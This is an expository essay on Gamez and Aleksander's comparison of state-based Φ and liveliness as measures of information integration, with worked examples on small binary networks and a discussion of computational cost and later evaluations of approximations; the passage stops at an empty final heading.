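# Gamez and Aleksander's comparison of state-based Φ and liveliness as measures of information integration

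## Why Gamez and Aleksander wanted a faster measure of integration

In 2011, David Gamez and Igor Aleksander published *Accuracy and performance of the state-based Φ and liveliness measures of information integration* in *Consciousness and Cognition*. The paper compares two measures of information integration, the extent to which a system as a whole specifies more information than its parts do separately. Some theorists think that consciousness depends on this quantity. If they are right, calculating it for a machine would be a way to find out whether the machine is conscious.

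State-based Φ (the Greek letter phi), which comes from Balduzzi and Tononi's *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2008), is the standard in the comparison. Its running time grows so steeply with the number of neurons that computing it is feasible only for very small networks. Liveliness, which measures whether a change in a neuron's input changes its output, takes far less computation. Gamez and Aleksander ran both measures on a set of test networks and found that liveliness scales much better and approximates state-based Φ reasonably well for some network topologies (patterns of connection).

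### States, bits and Tononi's theory

The neurons in these networks are binary, so each is either on or off, and a network's state is the pattern of these values across all its neurons at one moment. Two neurons have four possible states, ten have 1,024, and n have 2ⁿ. Finding a network in one state rules out all the others, so the state carries more information when there are more alternatives. When all the states are equally likely, the information in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states, so one of four states carries 2 bits and one of 1,024 carries 10 bits. When some states are more likely than others, the average information is lower. The general formula for this average is the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of state i.

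Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, motivates the connection with consciousness by comparing a person with a photodiode, a simple light sensor, as both face a screen that turns on and off. Both can tell light from dark, but presumably only the person sees anything. Tononi's explanation is that the photodiode has two possible states, so its response carries 1 bit, while the person who sees a lit screen has ruled out darkness and every other image the screen could have shown.

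A large number of possible states can't be enough for consciousness, though. A camera chip with a million photodiodes has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and nobody believes the camera is conscious. According to Tononi, the chip's photodiodes don't interact, so the camera would perform just as well if the chip were cut into a million pieces. The parts of a brain do affect one another, and experience seems to be unified in a matching way. Nobody can see the colours of a scene separately from its shapes, or the left half of the visual field separately from the right.

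Tononi concludes from this that consciousness is the capacity to integrate information, a view now called integrated information theory (IIT). Φ measures how much information a system can integrate. A complex is a group of neurons with Φ above zero that is not contained in a larger group with higher Φ, and the complex with the highest Φ in the system is its main complex. The thought experiments give decent support to the claim that information without integration is not enough for consciousness. They give much weaker support to the claim that information with integration is enough, which is the claim that matters for machines.

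Still, the theory appealed to people who build artificial systems, because Φ is defined without reference to biology. Tononi himself concluded that it should be possible to build conscious artifacts. In *Perception, Causation and the Scientific Study of Human and Machine Consciousness*, a lecture at Goldsmiths in London, Gamez (2010) called IIT the only current theory that could be used to make detailed predictions about the amount and contents of consciousness in an arbitrary system. Gamez thought that experiments had to begin with the waking human brain, the one system everybody agrees is conscious. In Gamez's view, machines could not be used to test the theory, but if it survived the experiments on humans, it could then be used to make predictions about machines.

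### The robot's eye

Gamez had already made such a prediction. He had a background in philosophy and did his PhD at the University of Essex from 2004 to 2008, as part of a project to build a conscious robot. The resulting study, *Information integration based predictions about the conscious states of a spiking neural network* (2010), concerns a network of about 18,000 neurons and 700,000 connections. The neurons are "spiking" because they communicate in brief pulses, as biological neurons do. The details are in the thesis behind the study, *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines* (2008).

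The network steered the eye of a simulated robot called SIMNOS and learned which eye movements brought red or blue objects into view. When a blue object appeared, a layer of neurons named Inhibition became active and cut off the network's visual input and motor output. The network then ran through eye movements without making them, until one produced the activity that represents a red object. That activity triggered a layer named Emotion, which reconnected the input and output.

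To find the conscious part, Gamez used an algorithm that Tononi and Olaf Sporns had published in 2003, five years before state-based Φ. The algorithm cuts a group of neurons in two, replaces the activity of one half with random noise, and measures how much information about that noise reaches the other half. Then it repeats the measurement in the opposite direction and adds the two results. The cut with the lowest total, after a correction for the size of the halves, determines the group's Φ. Finding every complex requires repeating this for each possible cut of each possible group.

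Tononi and Sporns admitted that an exhaustive search is practical for about two dozen elements at most, and Gamez's network had 17,544. He timed the calculation for a single cut on groups of various sizes, estimated the total time for networks of up to 4,000 neurons, and extrapolated to 18,000, which gave around 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ years. That is a long extrapolation, but the calculation would still be impractical if the estimate were too high by several hundred orders of magnitude.

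So Gamez took two shortcuts. For each group, he examined only a sample of the possible cuts, orders of magnitude fewer than the 10,000 per size of cut that Tononi and Sporns had suggested. And instead of checking every group, he and his colleague Richard Newcombe grew groups from a seed. The program starts with one neuron, adds a connected neuron, and keeps it if Φ rises or drops it if Φ falls. When no connected neuron raises Φ, the program counts the group as a complex. Even so, two desktop computers needed 4.5 days for the 8,192 neurons of the visual input layer and 3.5 days for the 25 neurons of Inhibition. Inhibition took so long because the group grown from each neuron kept expanding until it reached the limit of 150 neurons that Gamez had set.

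Gamez tested the seed method on the six eight-element example networks from the 2003 paper, for which the right answers were available. It found the highest-Φ complex for every element. It also reported false complexes in three of the networks, probably because the order in which neurons join a group affects where the growth stops. In another network it missed a genuine complex of all eight elements, because a group grown from a seed can stop at a small complex with high Φ and never reach a larger one, with lower Φ, that contains it. These tests did not sample cuts. On the large network, sampling added another error, which would usually make Φ too high because the program could easily miss the weakest cut.

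With those reservations, the main complex had 91 neurons and a Φ of 103. It included all of Inhibition, most of Emotion and scattered neurons from other layers. Tononi's theory therefore implied that these 91 neurons were the only conscious part of the network. But some groups that the program was still expanding had a Φ of 129 when they reached the size limit, so the true main complex may well have been a different one.

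The prediction was also strange. While the network steered the eye, the only active neurons in the main complex were in Inhibition and Emotion, and none of these represented anything in the robot's surroundings. Gamez concluded that, on this reading of the theory, the network would have been conscious without being conscious *of* anything. He took this as a sign of a problem with attributing all the consciousness to one complex when several overlapping complexes had nearly the same Φ.

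Aleksander, an engineer at Imperial College London, examined the thesis. In his own theory, the central requirement for consciousness is "depiction", a state that represents the world from the system's point of view. Gamez had applied that theory to the same network and got a different answer, that the conscious neurons were those that combined visual information with information about the eye's movements. These neurons lay in two layers outside both Inhibition and Emotion. In 2009 Gamez moved to Imperial to work with Aleksander on a new way of analysing neural networks for consciousness.

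### Four faces

Their first experiments used weightless neurons, a much simpler kind that Aleksander favoured. A weightless neuron looks up its input pattern in a table of stored patterns, each with an output of 1 or 0, whereas an ordinary artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. The experimenter sets how many inputs can differ for a pattern to still count as a match. If nothing in the table matches, the neuron outputs 1 or 0 at random. Training adds entries to the table, and if two training examples have opposite outputs for the same input pattern, the neuron deletes the entry.

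Aleksander and Gamez (2009), in *Iconic Training and Effective Information*, arranged 9,604 of these neurons in a 98 by 98 grid, one for each pixel of a black-and-white picture. They trained the grid on the faces of Einstein, Mandela, Obama and Sarkozy. For each face, they set the grid to the picture, and every neuron stored its current input pattern along with the value of its own pixel. In a well-connected network, each face became a stable state, one the network stays in once it gets there.

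The authors wanted to know how the connections affect effective information, which is how far a network's present state narrows down what its previous state was. Strictly, the previous state is the one a single step earlier, but they used the state the network started in before it settled, which is easier to handle in a network that ends up in a few stable states.

With 32 random connections per neuron, the network settled into one of the four faces from every random start Aleksander and Gamez tried. The grid has 2⁹⁶⁰⁴ possible states. If a quarter of them lead to each face, then 2⁹⁶⁰² starting states could have led to Einstein's. The effective information is the difference between the two entropies, 9,604 − 9,602 = 2 bits. For t faces with equal shares of the starting states, it is log₂ t. Two bits is tiny for a network of this size, and the figure assumes equal shares, which nobody could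 check by counting. Aleksander and Gamez expected a proper step-by-step calculation to give a considerably higher figure.

When they cut the connections to six per neuron, the pictures of Einstein and Mandela merged into a single blurred face. Half of all starting states now led to that face, so reaching it gave only 1 bit of information. The faces merged because of the deleted table entries. Both pictures have large white areas, so a neuron with few inputs often receives the same pattern from both faces even where its own pixel should differ, which leaves it nothing useful to store.

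Local connections had a different effect. In one version each neuron received input only from a 5 by 5 patch around it. This network still recovered a face when it started from that face with 70 per cent noise. When it started from pure noise, it settled into a patchwork of pieces of different faces, and it never produced the same patchwork twice in 30 trials. Larger patches gave less fragmented pictures. Since fewer starting states led to each final state, the effective information was higher than 2 bits, though the authors couldn't calculate how much higher. They pointed out that the extra bits were of little use, because a jumble of faces corresponds to nothing in the world. I think the most interesting result of the experiments is that a network can generate more information by becoming worse at its task.

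Two further experiments tested how robust the good behaviour was. In the first, Gamez and Aleksander removed all direct connections between the top two quarters of the grid. With 30 connections per neuron, the network was slower but still filled in the missing part of the face by other routes. With eight, it failed to recover the face. In the second, they added another grid as a kind of retina and showed it part of a face, which the first grid completed. Arriving at a face again gave 2 bits, now in a system of 19,208 neurons.

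None of this measured integration, because effective information can be high even in a network whose parts don't interact, as in Tononi's camera. Distinguishing such a network from an integrated one requires the full Φ calculation. Aleksander and Gamez were still writing software for it and could only guess at the results. They thought the calculation would probably find one large complex in the randomly connected grid, and small complexes with high Φ in the locally connected one, following the borders of the patchwork.

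That software could not have analyzed a grid of 9,604 neurons. In the Goldsmiths lecture, Gamez gave a predicted time of 10¹⁰ years for a system of just 30 elements. The shortcuts from Essex were little help, since they had taken days to produce results of unknown accuracy and were for an older algorithm that ignored the network's current state. Aleksander had published work on liveliness as early as 1973, and calculating it required no search through groups and cuts.

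Liveliness might not find the same integrated areas as state-based Φ. The lecture listed how to evaluate the accuracy of different information integration algorithms as an open problem. One way is to run both algorithms on networks small enough for the slower one to finish. The manual for SpikeStream, Gamez's program for simulating and analysing neural networks, includes a set of networks built for this comparison, each with 12 weightless neurons.

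## How state-based Φ is calculated and why its cost grows so fast

Balduzzi and Tononi designed state-based Φ to depend on how neurons affect one another, regardless of the activity they produce. In *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, they illustrate this with four neurons that count in binary from 0000 to 1111 and then start again. In one version of the network, the neurons are connected, and each neuron's next value depends on its inputs. In the other, the neurons are not connected, and each plays back a fixed list of values, so the first alternates between 0 and 1, the second between 00 and 11, and so on.

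The two networks go through the same sequence of states, so a measure based on correlations would give them the same score. But Φ is 4 bits or 0.19 bits in the connected version, depending on the state, and always zero in the playback version. This difference is the best argument for using Φ even though it is slow to calculate. If consciousness depends on the parts of a system working together, then a recording of a conscious system shouldn't count as conscious, and a measure of consciousness shouldn't give the two the same score.

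Φ also changes with a network's state. In the small networks that Balduzzi and Tononi tested, it was low when every neuron was off or every neuron was on, and highest somewhere in between. They compare the two extremes with coma and epileptic seizures, respectively, in which people lose consciousness. The match is encouraging, but the networks had a dozen neurons or fewer, and much else changes in a coma besides the number of active neurons.

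They also stored six patterns in an eight-neuron Hopfield network, which settles into stored patterns much as Aleksander and Gamez's grid settled into faces. Of the network's 256 possible states, the six stored patterns had the lowest Φ. Once the network has settled, each part alone narrows down the past state so well that the whole adds little. If the same holds for the grid, its Φ would be low whenever it showed a recognisable face, which is when Aleksander's theory gives the most reason to call it conscious.

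### From the present state to the past

The calculation assumes that time passes in steps, that a neuron's next value depends only on its inputs one step earlier, and that the rule each neuron follows is known. To represent complete ignorance about the past, it starts by giving the same probability to all 2ⁿ previous states of a network of n binary neurons, including states that the network would never enter if left alone.

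The next step is to put the network into each of these states in turn and check whether the present state follows. States that could not have led to the present one get a probability of zero. If the neurons follow fixed rules, the remaining states share the probability equally. If the neurons are partly random, Bayes' rule gives more weight to past states that were more likely to produce the present one. Effective information is the drop in entropy from its starting value of n bits, so it cannot exceed n bits.

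In a network of three neurons where each turns on only if the other two were both on, the present state 001 has only one possible past state, 110. The first two neurons must have been on because the third is on now, and the third must have been off because otherwise the other two would be on now as well. The effective information is therefore 3 − 0 = 3 bits. If the present state is 000, there are four possible past states (all three neurons off, or any one of them on), and the effective information is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

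### Comparing the whole with its parts

In a network of four neurons arranged in two pairs, where the neurons in each pair copy each other, the present state determines the past state exactly. The effective information is therefore 4 bits, even though the two pairs are not connected.

To find how much information the whole network generates beyond its parts, the algorithm divides the network into parts and repeats the calculation for each one. It treats input from outside a part as noise by averaging over all the values that input could have had. This gives each part a set of probabilities for its own past states. Multiplying the parts' probabilities together gives a probability q for each past state of the full network. The algorithm then compares q with p, the probability calculated from the whole network, using the relative entropy Σ p log₂(p/q), summed over all past states. The relative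 entropy is zero when the parts together give the same probabilities as the whole.

For the two copying pairs, a cut between the pairs correctly gives zero. If the cut instead puts one member of each pair on each side, every input comes from the other side and is treated as noise. Each of the 16 past states then has probability 1/16 under the parts, and the loss is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Because a badly chosen cut can make two unrelated pairs look highly integrated, Φ has to be measured across the network's weakest link, the minimum information partition.

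The information lost across different partitions is not directly comparable. Cutting off a single neuron usually loses less than cutting a network in half, and cutting it into many pieces usually loses more than cutting it into two. Balduzzi and Tononi correct for this by dividing each loss by a normalisation factor. For binary neurons, this is the number of neurons in the smallest part multiplied by the number of other parts. In a network of eight neurons, the factor is 1 for cutting off one neuron, 4 for cutting the network in half and 7 for separating all eight. The partition with the smallest normalised loss is the minimum information partition, and Φ is the loss across it before normalisation.

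The definition also counts leaving the network in one piece as a partition. The loss for this partition would otherwise always be zero, so it would always be chosen. Balduzzi and Tononi therefore set its loss to the network's full effective information and its normalisation factor to n. This changes the result for one of the networks below.

These steps give Φ for one group of neurons. As with the 2003 algorithm, finding the complexes means repeating the calculation for every group. No group can safely be skipped, because the Φ of a small group is a poor predictor of the Φ of a larger group that contains it. When Balduzzi and Tononi added three neurons to the three-neuron network above, each copying one of the originals, the original three still had a Φ of 3 bits in state 001, but all six together had a Φ of zero because the copies added nothing. In another of their examples, a network of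 tightly connected modules with few links between them, each module had a Φ of 1.2 bits and the whole network had a Φ of 0.7 bits, and both the modules and the whole network count as complexes.

### Three networks of two neurons

For two neurons, A and B, the entire calculation fits in a small table. The examples here were calculated for this report from Balduzzi and Tononi's definitions. Each state lists A's value first. The "whole" columns give the probability of each past state given the pair's present state, and the "parts" columns give the product of the probabilities that A and B imply separately.

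| Past state | Copy, now 10: whole | Copy: parts | XOR, now 00: whole | XOR: parts | AND, now 00: whole | AND: parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| 01 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 11 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/9 |
| Loss across the split | 2 bits | | 1 bit | | about 0.25 bits | |

In the first network, each neuron copies the other. If the pair is now in state 10, it must have been in state 01, so the effective information is 2 bits. A's present value depends only on B's past value, so once B is treated as noise, A's value gives no information about A's own past. The same is true of B. When the neurons are considered separately, each past state therefore has a probability of 1/4, and the loss is log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 bits. Splitting the pair loses all the information, so Φ = 2 bits.

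In the second network both neurons compute A XOR B, which is on when exactly one of the two inputs is on. State 00 could have followed 00 or 11, so the effective information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. XOR with a random input is random, so again neither neuron's value implies anything about its own past, and Φ = 1 bit. Balduzzi and Tononi show that a network of this type has a Φ of 1 bit however many neurons it contains, because every neuron computes the same function and one can infer from the state only whether the number of active neurons was odd or even.

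The third network computes A AND B in both neurons. State 00 could have followed anything except 11, so three past states have a probability of 1/3 each, and the effective information is 2 − log₂ 3, about 0.415 bits. This time the separate neurons carry some information. If A was off before, it is certain to be off now. If A was on, it had a half chance of being off now, depending on B. So the fact that A is off makes it twice as likely that A was off before, 2/3 against 1/3. The same is true of B, and multiplying the two gives 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9. The loss across the split is

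(1/3) log₂(3/4) + (2/3) log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.25 bits.

Φ is about 0.25 bits if the algorithm considers only divisions into two parts. The full definition also considers the undivided pair, which has a normalised loss of 0.415/2, or about 0.21. This is less than 0.25/1, so the undivided pair becomes the minimum information partition and Φ rises to 0.415 bits. Adding a candidate to a search for a minimum can raise the result here because the algorithm chooses the partition by its normalised loss but reports the loss without the normalisation.

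Balduzzi and Tononi use only two-part splits in most of their examples, to save computation, and they show that this gives a lower bound on the average Φ. The copying and XOR networks have the same Φ whether the search covers only two-part splits or all partitions. But a comparison between Φ and a measure that takes less computation has to specify which version of the search produced the Φ value.

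The AND network also shows how much Φ depends on the state. If both neurons are on, both must have been on before, so the effective information is the full 2 bits. But A can only be on if A was on before, and likewise for B. Each neuron's current state is therefore enough to determine its own previous state, so Φ is zero. The same effect lowers Φ in larger networks when every neuron is active.

Values as small as the AND pair's may not mean much in practice. SpikeStream can calculate state-based Φ for weightless neurons, and Gamez notes in its manual that many networks contain large numbers of meaningless complexes with low Φ. By default, the program hides every complex below 1 bit, which would keep the XOR pair and hide the AND pair under either version of the definition.

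A deeper problem with calling any of these values exact is that Φ depends on what counts as a single element. One of Balduzzi and Tononi's examples is a neuron that turns on only if all eight of its inputs were on. When it is on, the nine-neuron network has a Φ of 8 bits. If the same neuron is built from a hierarchy of two-input AND gates, the network's Φ falls to 1 bit, because everything passes through a bottleneck near the top. Balduzzi and Tononi conclude that the analysis must start from elementary components, but they leave the question of when a component is elementary to future work. This is a difficulty for weightless neurons, because the simulation treats each one as a single unit, while any circuit that looked up its table would consist of many smaller units.

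### Counting the work

The two-neuron networks needed one split each, but the number rises quickly with size. Each neuron in a group of k can go on either side of a split, which makes 2ᵏ arrangements. Swapping the sides gives the same split, and neither side can be empty, so there are 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 different splits, or 511 for a group of ten. Adding up the splits for every group in a network of n neurons gives (3ⁿ + 1)/2 − 2ⁿ, so each extra neuron roughly triples the total.

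The full definition of state-based Φ allows a network to be divided into any number of parts, so the number of possible partitions grows by a larger factor with each added neuron. Adding one neuron to a network of 10 multiplies the number by about six, and adding one to a network of 20 multiplies it by more than nine.

| Neurons | Groups of two or more | Two-part splits of all groups | All partitions of all groups |
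|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,013 | 28,501 | about 680,000 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1.7 billion | about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 30 | about 1 billion | about 10¹⁴ | about 10²⁵ |

Each of these partitions requires comparing two probability distributions, which cover 2ᵏ past states for a group of k neurons. With two-part splits only, a straightforward program has to go through about 4.8 million pairs of probabilities for ten neurons and about 4.8 × 10¹³ for 20. At a billion pairs per second, a computer would finish the smaller network almost instantly and the larger one in about 13 hours.

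The 13-hour calculation covers only a single present state. Because state-based Φ depends on the network's state, which is one of the measure's chief attractions, a complete analysis must repeat the calculation for every state the network can enter. Twenty neurons have 1,048,576 possible states, so if the network could enter all of them, the analysis would take about 1,600 years.

Gamez and Aleksander attributed the long computation time to the algorithm's "factorial dependencies", a term Gamez also uses in the SpikeStream manual. Neither partition count grows as fast as a factorial, which is already about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 neurons. The term probably refers to the formula for the number of ways to choose k neurons out of n, n!/(k!(n − k)!), which applies both to choosing the groups and to dividing them. The difference hardly matters in practice, because checking the 10²⁵ partitions of a 30-neuron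 network at ten million per second would still take about 30 billion years. This is in the same range as Gamez's prediction of 10¹⁰ years for 30 elements.

A group's Φ must be zero if one of its neurons has no connection to the rest, so SpikeStream has a setting that avoids some of the work by discarding such groups early. This helps with sparse networks, where many groups are disconnected. It doesn't help when every neuron connects to every other, and integrated networks tend to have many connections.

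Faster computers don't help much either. Even when the program checks only two-part splits, each added neuron multiplies the number of probabilities to compare by about five, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about four more neurons in the same time. In *The Informational Mind and the Information Integration Theory of Consciousness*, published three years after the comparison with liveliness, Gamez put the practical limit at about 20 elements.

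Balduzzi and Tononi recognized from the start that computing Φ for parts of the human brain would not be feasible, even for someone who knew all the connections and what every neuron did with its inputs. They thought it would still be possible to use heuristics, estimates and relative comparisons.

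## How liveliness is calculated and how closely it matched Φ

Liveliness, a property of a network's elements, started out as a way to predict whether a random network would be stable. Aleksander and P. Atlas used it for this in 1973. Stuart Kauffman's 1969 paper *Metabolic stability and epigenesis in randomly constructed genetic nets* had already modelled genes as on-off devices wired together at random. Its results suggested that such networks behave in a very orderly way if only two or three other genes directly affect each gene.

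A rough calculation shows why the two are related. Suppose each element feeds K others on average and follows a randomly chosen rule, so that flipping one of its inputs changes its output half the time. Flipping one element then causes about K/2 changes at the next step. The disturbance stays about the same size when K is 2, but when K is 10 it grows fivefold at each step until it has spread through much of the network. By this estimate, three inputs are already slightly too many to keep the disturbance from growing, so the estimate fits Kauffman's result only loosely.

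Liveliness depends on an element's rule and often on the current values of its inputs. If both inputs of an AND gate are on, flipping either one turns the gate off, so both connections are live. If both are off, flipping just one leaves the gate off, so neither connection is live. If exactly one is on, only the connection from the input that is off is live. With an XOR gate, flipping either input always changes the output, so both connections are live whatever the inputs are.

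In his early work, Aleksander averaged liveliness over all the states of a network, which gives each connection to an AND gate a liveliness of 1/2 and each connection to an XOR gate 1. He and Gamez compared Φ with a version that applies to one state at a time.

### From connections to clusters

Gamez built both measures into SpikeStream, whose manual gives the rules for liveliness. The liveliness of a connection is the probability that it will influence whether the receiving neuron fires at the next time step. In a network with fixed rules, this is always 0 or 1. Weightless neurons can be partly random, so a connection presumably has a liveliness of 1/2 if the neuron recognises its present input but would not recognise it with that connection's value flipped.

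The liveliness of a neuron is the sum over all the connections coming into it. Neurons joined by live connections form a cluster, which is the counterpart of a complex. The liveliness of a cluster of n neurons is

λ_c = λ_tot × (λ_tot / n²),

where λ_tot is the sum of the livelinesses of its neurons. The most that λ_tot can be is n², when every neuron has a live connection from every neuron in the cluster, including itself. The formula therefore multiplies the total by the fraction of the maximum that the cluster reaches. Without this factor, a large cluster with few connections could score as high as a small, dense one.

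In the three-neuron network from the last section, each neuron turns on only if the other two were both on. When A and B are on and C is off, flipping C would turn A on at the next step, but flipping B would make no difference to A, because C is off. So A has one live connection, and by the same reasoning so does B. Both of C's inputs are on, so flipping either would keep C from turning on, and C has two live connections. The total is 4, and all three neurons belong to one cluster, whose liveliness is 4 × 4/9, or about 1.78.

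For a neuron with m inputs, the program calculates liveliness by looking up the output for the present input pattern and for each of the m patterns that differ from it in one input. It doesn't have to search through groups or partitions. A network of 12 neurons with five inputs each needs 72 lookups, whereas a straightforward calculation of Φ for the same network, using only two-part splits, goes through about 120 million pairs of probabilities.

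The gap between the computation needed for Φ and for liveliness widens quickly as networks grow. For liveliness, the 9,604-neuron grid that Aleksander and Gamez trained on faces, with 32 connections per neuron, would need about 317,000 lookups. Finding the clusters takes little more than another pass through the connections. If every neuron connects to every other, doubling the number of neurons quadruples the number of connections, but the computation for Φ grows much faster than that. Each lookup takes longer when a neuron has many stored patterns to check, but this doesn't change the comparison much.

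### The test networks and the result

The manual describes two sets of test networks, all made of weightless neurons. The first set was for exploring ideas about information integration, and its networks have four neurons each. Each network comes with all 16 of its possible states and is named for its wiring and its neurons' rule, as in "A<->B; A->C; C<->D. XOR". The second set was for the comparison with Φ, and the manual calls it "a selection of 12 neuron networks". This most naturally means networks of 12 neurons, though it could mean a dozen networks. Twelve neurons would be a sensible size, since the full search would cover about 28 million partitions for each state, which a computer can get through.

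Gamez measured how the time needed to calculate Φ grows with network size, using random networks in which each neuron was connected to five others and had five entries in its table. He timed the analysis of a single random state on a single-core 3.2 GHz Pentium 4, and predicted the times for networks too large for the analysis to finish.

There is no obvious way to score the agreement, because Φ is in bits and the liveliness of a cluster is a weighted count of connections, so their values can't be expected to match. In *Are Information or Data Patterns Correlated with Consciousness?*, Gamez (2014) says that two results of an integration analysis match fully if they have the same main complex, the same Φ and the same informational relationships, and partially if, for example, Φ is the same but the complexes are in different places. A useful comparison for liveliness is whether it picks out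 the same neurons as Φ and ranks networks and states in the same order.

The abstract of the 2011 paper doesn't specify the topologies for which liveliness approximates Φ reasonably well. Working out some cases by hand from the two definitions shows what kinds of wiring make the approximation poor. The figures below come from these calculations, not from Gamez and Aleksander's tests.

### Where the two measures part ways

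The two measures agree on a network with no connections, such as the camera chip or the neurons that play back a fixed list, because it has no live connections and no Φ. They also agree on two separate pairs of neurons in which the members of each pair copy each other. The two clusters found using liveliness contain the same neurons as the two complexes found using Φ.

Liveliness also agrees well with Φ for a ring in which each neuron copies the one before it, since neither measure depends on the ring's size. Every connection is live, so a ring of n neurons has a total liveliness of n and a cluster liveliness of n × n/n² = 1. Cutting the ring in two severs two connections and loses 2 bits, whether the ring has two neurons or 12.

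The table gives these results along with several less happy ones. Φ is calculated with two-part splits only.

| Network | State | Live connections | Cluster liveliness | Φ of the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons copying each other | 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 bits |
| Ring of 12 copying neurons | any | 12 | 1 | 2 bits |
| Two neurons, both A XOR B | 00 | 4 | 4 | 1 bit |
| Twelve XOR neurons, each with all 12 as inputs | any possible | 144 | 144 | 1 bit |
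| Two neurons, both A AND B | 00 | 0 | no cluster | about 0.25 bits |
| Two neurons, both A AND B | 11 | 4 | 4 | 0 bits |
| A<->B; A->C; C<->D, XOR | any | 5 | about 1.56 | 1 bit |

The copying pair has higher Φ than the XOR pair but lower liveliness, partly because each XOR neuron has a connection to itself. If the program left out these self-connections, the XOR pair would have two live connections and a cluster liveliness of 1, the same as the copying pair.

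Both XOR neurons compute the same thing, but liveliness adds up the influences on each neuron separately, so it doesn't account for the duplication. With 12 such neurons, liveliness reaches the highest value possible for a cluster of that size, while Φ is still 1 bit. This is an extreme case, since two neurons in a randomly connected network will rarely share all their inputs. But the problem affects the kind of uniform network that, according to *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, cannot have high Φ.

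A milder form of duplication occurs when neurons copy others. The three copying neurons that reduced the Φ of the enlarged AND network to zero lower its liveliness only from 1.78 to 7 × 7/36, or about 1.36, in the state worked through above, and the copies join the cluster. The density factor correctly lowers liveliness, but by far too little to match the drop in Φ.

The match is worse for the AND pair, because liveliness ranks its two possible states in the wrong order. In state 00, no connections are live, but Φ is slightly above zero. In state 11, all four connections are live and liveliness is at its maximum, but Φ is zero. Each neuron depends on the other, but that dependence adds no information about the past beyond what the neurons provide separately.

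Liveliness should match Φ more closely in networks of ordinary threshold neurons. Suppose each neuron has 12 inputs and fires when at least six are on. Its connections can be live only when five or six inputs are on, because otherwise no single flip takes it across the threshold. Liveliness is therefore zero when none or all of the network's neurons are firing, and highest in between. Φ behaved in roughly the same way in Balduzzi and Tononi's examples.

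### Weak links and the direction of time

The last network in the table is one of SpikeStream's own. A and B are connected in both directions, as are C and D, and a single connection runs from A to C. C has two inputs and the other three neurons have one each. An XOR of a single input copies that input.

All five connections are live in every state, so all four neurons form one cluster. C has a liveliness of 2 and the others have 1 each, which makes the cluster's liveliness 5 × 5/16, or about 1.56. A and B alone would have a liveliness of 1. Φ ranks the two groups in the opposite order. A and B have a Φ of 2 bits, the highest of any group, so they form the main complex, which excludes C, the liveliest neuron. The whole network has a Φ of 1 bit, because cutting the connection from A to C loses 1 bit.

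Without the connection from A to C, the two measures would give the same two pairs. Liveliness skips the slow search for the weakest link, so one live connection is enough to merge two clusters, however dense each is internally. This makes liveliness risky for finding the boundaries between integrated areas in a network of tightly connected modules with a few links between them.

Some disagreements arise more simply, because Φ measures how much information the present state gives about the previous one, while liveliness measures how the present state can affect the next. In the three-neuron AND network, when only C is on, Φ is 3 bits and all three neurons belong to the complex. The only live connections in that state are between A and B, so the liveliness cluster excludes C.

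The previous state must have had A and B on and C off. As calculated above, liveliness in that state joins all three neurons into one cluster. So in this example the measures agree on the location if Φ at each step is compared with liveliness one step earlier. This comparison is easy with a recording of a running network, but harder for an isolated state that could have followed several others. It doesn't remove the disagreement for the AND pair in state 11, because the previous state there was also 11.

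## What a cheap measure can show about artificial systems

Gamez and Aleksander could check liveliness against state-based Φ only on networks small enough for Φ to be calculated, where no substitute is needed. A measure that takes less computation would be useful for larger networks, such as the 9,604-neuron grid or the robot's network of 18,000 neurons, but the correct values for those are unknown. The usefulness of liveliness there depends largely on whether its agreement with Φ on small networks holds on large ones.

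Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, treat agreement with Φ on small networks as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a measure on large ones. They generated 2,032 random networks of three to six neurons, in which a neuron turns on when its active excitatory inputs outnumber its active inhibitory ones. They then compared Φ 3.0, the version Tononi's group introduced in 2014, with 14 other measures, which did not include liveliness.

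Φ 3.0 is even slower to compute than its predecessor. The computation grows as n × 53ⁿ, so each extra neuron multiplies it by more than 53, and the practical limit is about 10 to 12 neurons unless special assumptions hold. The table gives some of the correlations, with those for state-by-state values in the first column of figures and those for each network's highest value across all its states in the second.

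| Measure | Correlation with Φ 3.0 in each state | Correlation with peak Φ 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Φ 3.0, cutting off only single neurons | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Φ 3.0, taking the whole network as the main complex | 0.936 | 0.977 |
| State-based Φ from 2008 | 0.622 | 0.838 |
| Number of states the network can reach | not defined | 0.827 |
| Φ*, a measure for recorded activity | not defined | 0.816 |
| Compressibility of recorded activity | not defined | 0.722 |
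| Mutual information | not defined | 0.306 |

(The top two rows are linear correlations and the rest are rank correlations.)

The top two rows list shortcuts that follow the definition of Φ 3.0 but skip part of the search. They are very accurate but save little computation, because the remaining work still grows exponentially. Nilsen and colleagues expect them to allow only slightly larger networks.

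The shortcuts may also be accurate partly because the networks are small. The first shortcut checks only splits that separate one neuron from the rest. In a network of three neurons, that covers every two-part split. With six neurons it checks 6 of 31 splits, and with 20 it would check 20 of 524,287. In a large network made of two dense halves joined by a weak link, it would miss the split between the halves, where the network is most weakly connected.

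The measures in the bottom four rows save far more computation, but most of them indicate low Φ more reliably than high Φ. A low score usually means that peak Φ is low, while a high score is compatible with a wide range of values. Part of the correlation also comes from easy cases. When Nilsen and colleagues removed the networks with a peak Φ of exactly 0 or 1, which were mostly unintegrated networks and simple loops, the correlation for reachable states fell from 0.827 to 0.703. They conclude that the best of these measures could help compare groups of networks but are unreliable for any single network.

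Mean Φ rose from 0.015 in the three-neuron networks to 0.386 in the six-neuron ones. If that trend continues, large networks will fall mostly in the range where the faster measures perform worst, which would make it harder to extrapolate from these results.

Liveliness at least gives a value for each state using only each neuron's rule, which the other easily computed measures don't do. Counting the reachable states requires a transition table for the entire network. Liveliness would be worth putting through the same test.

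### Why similar measures disagree

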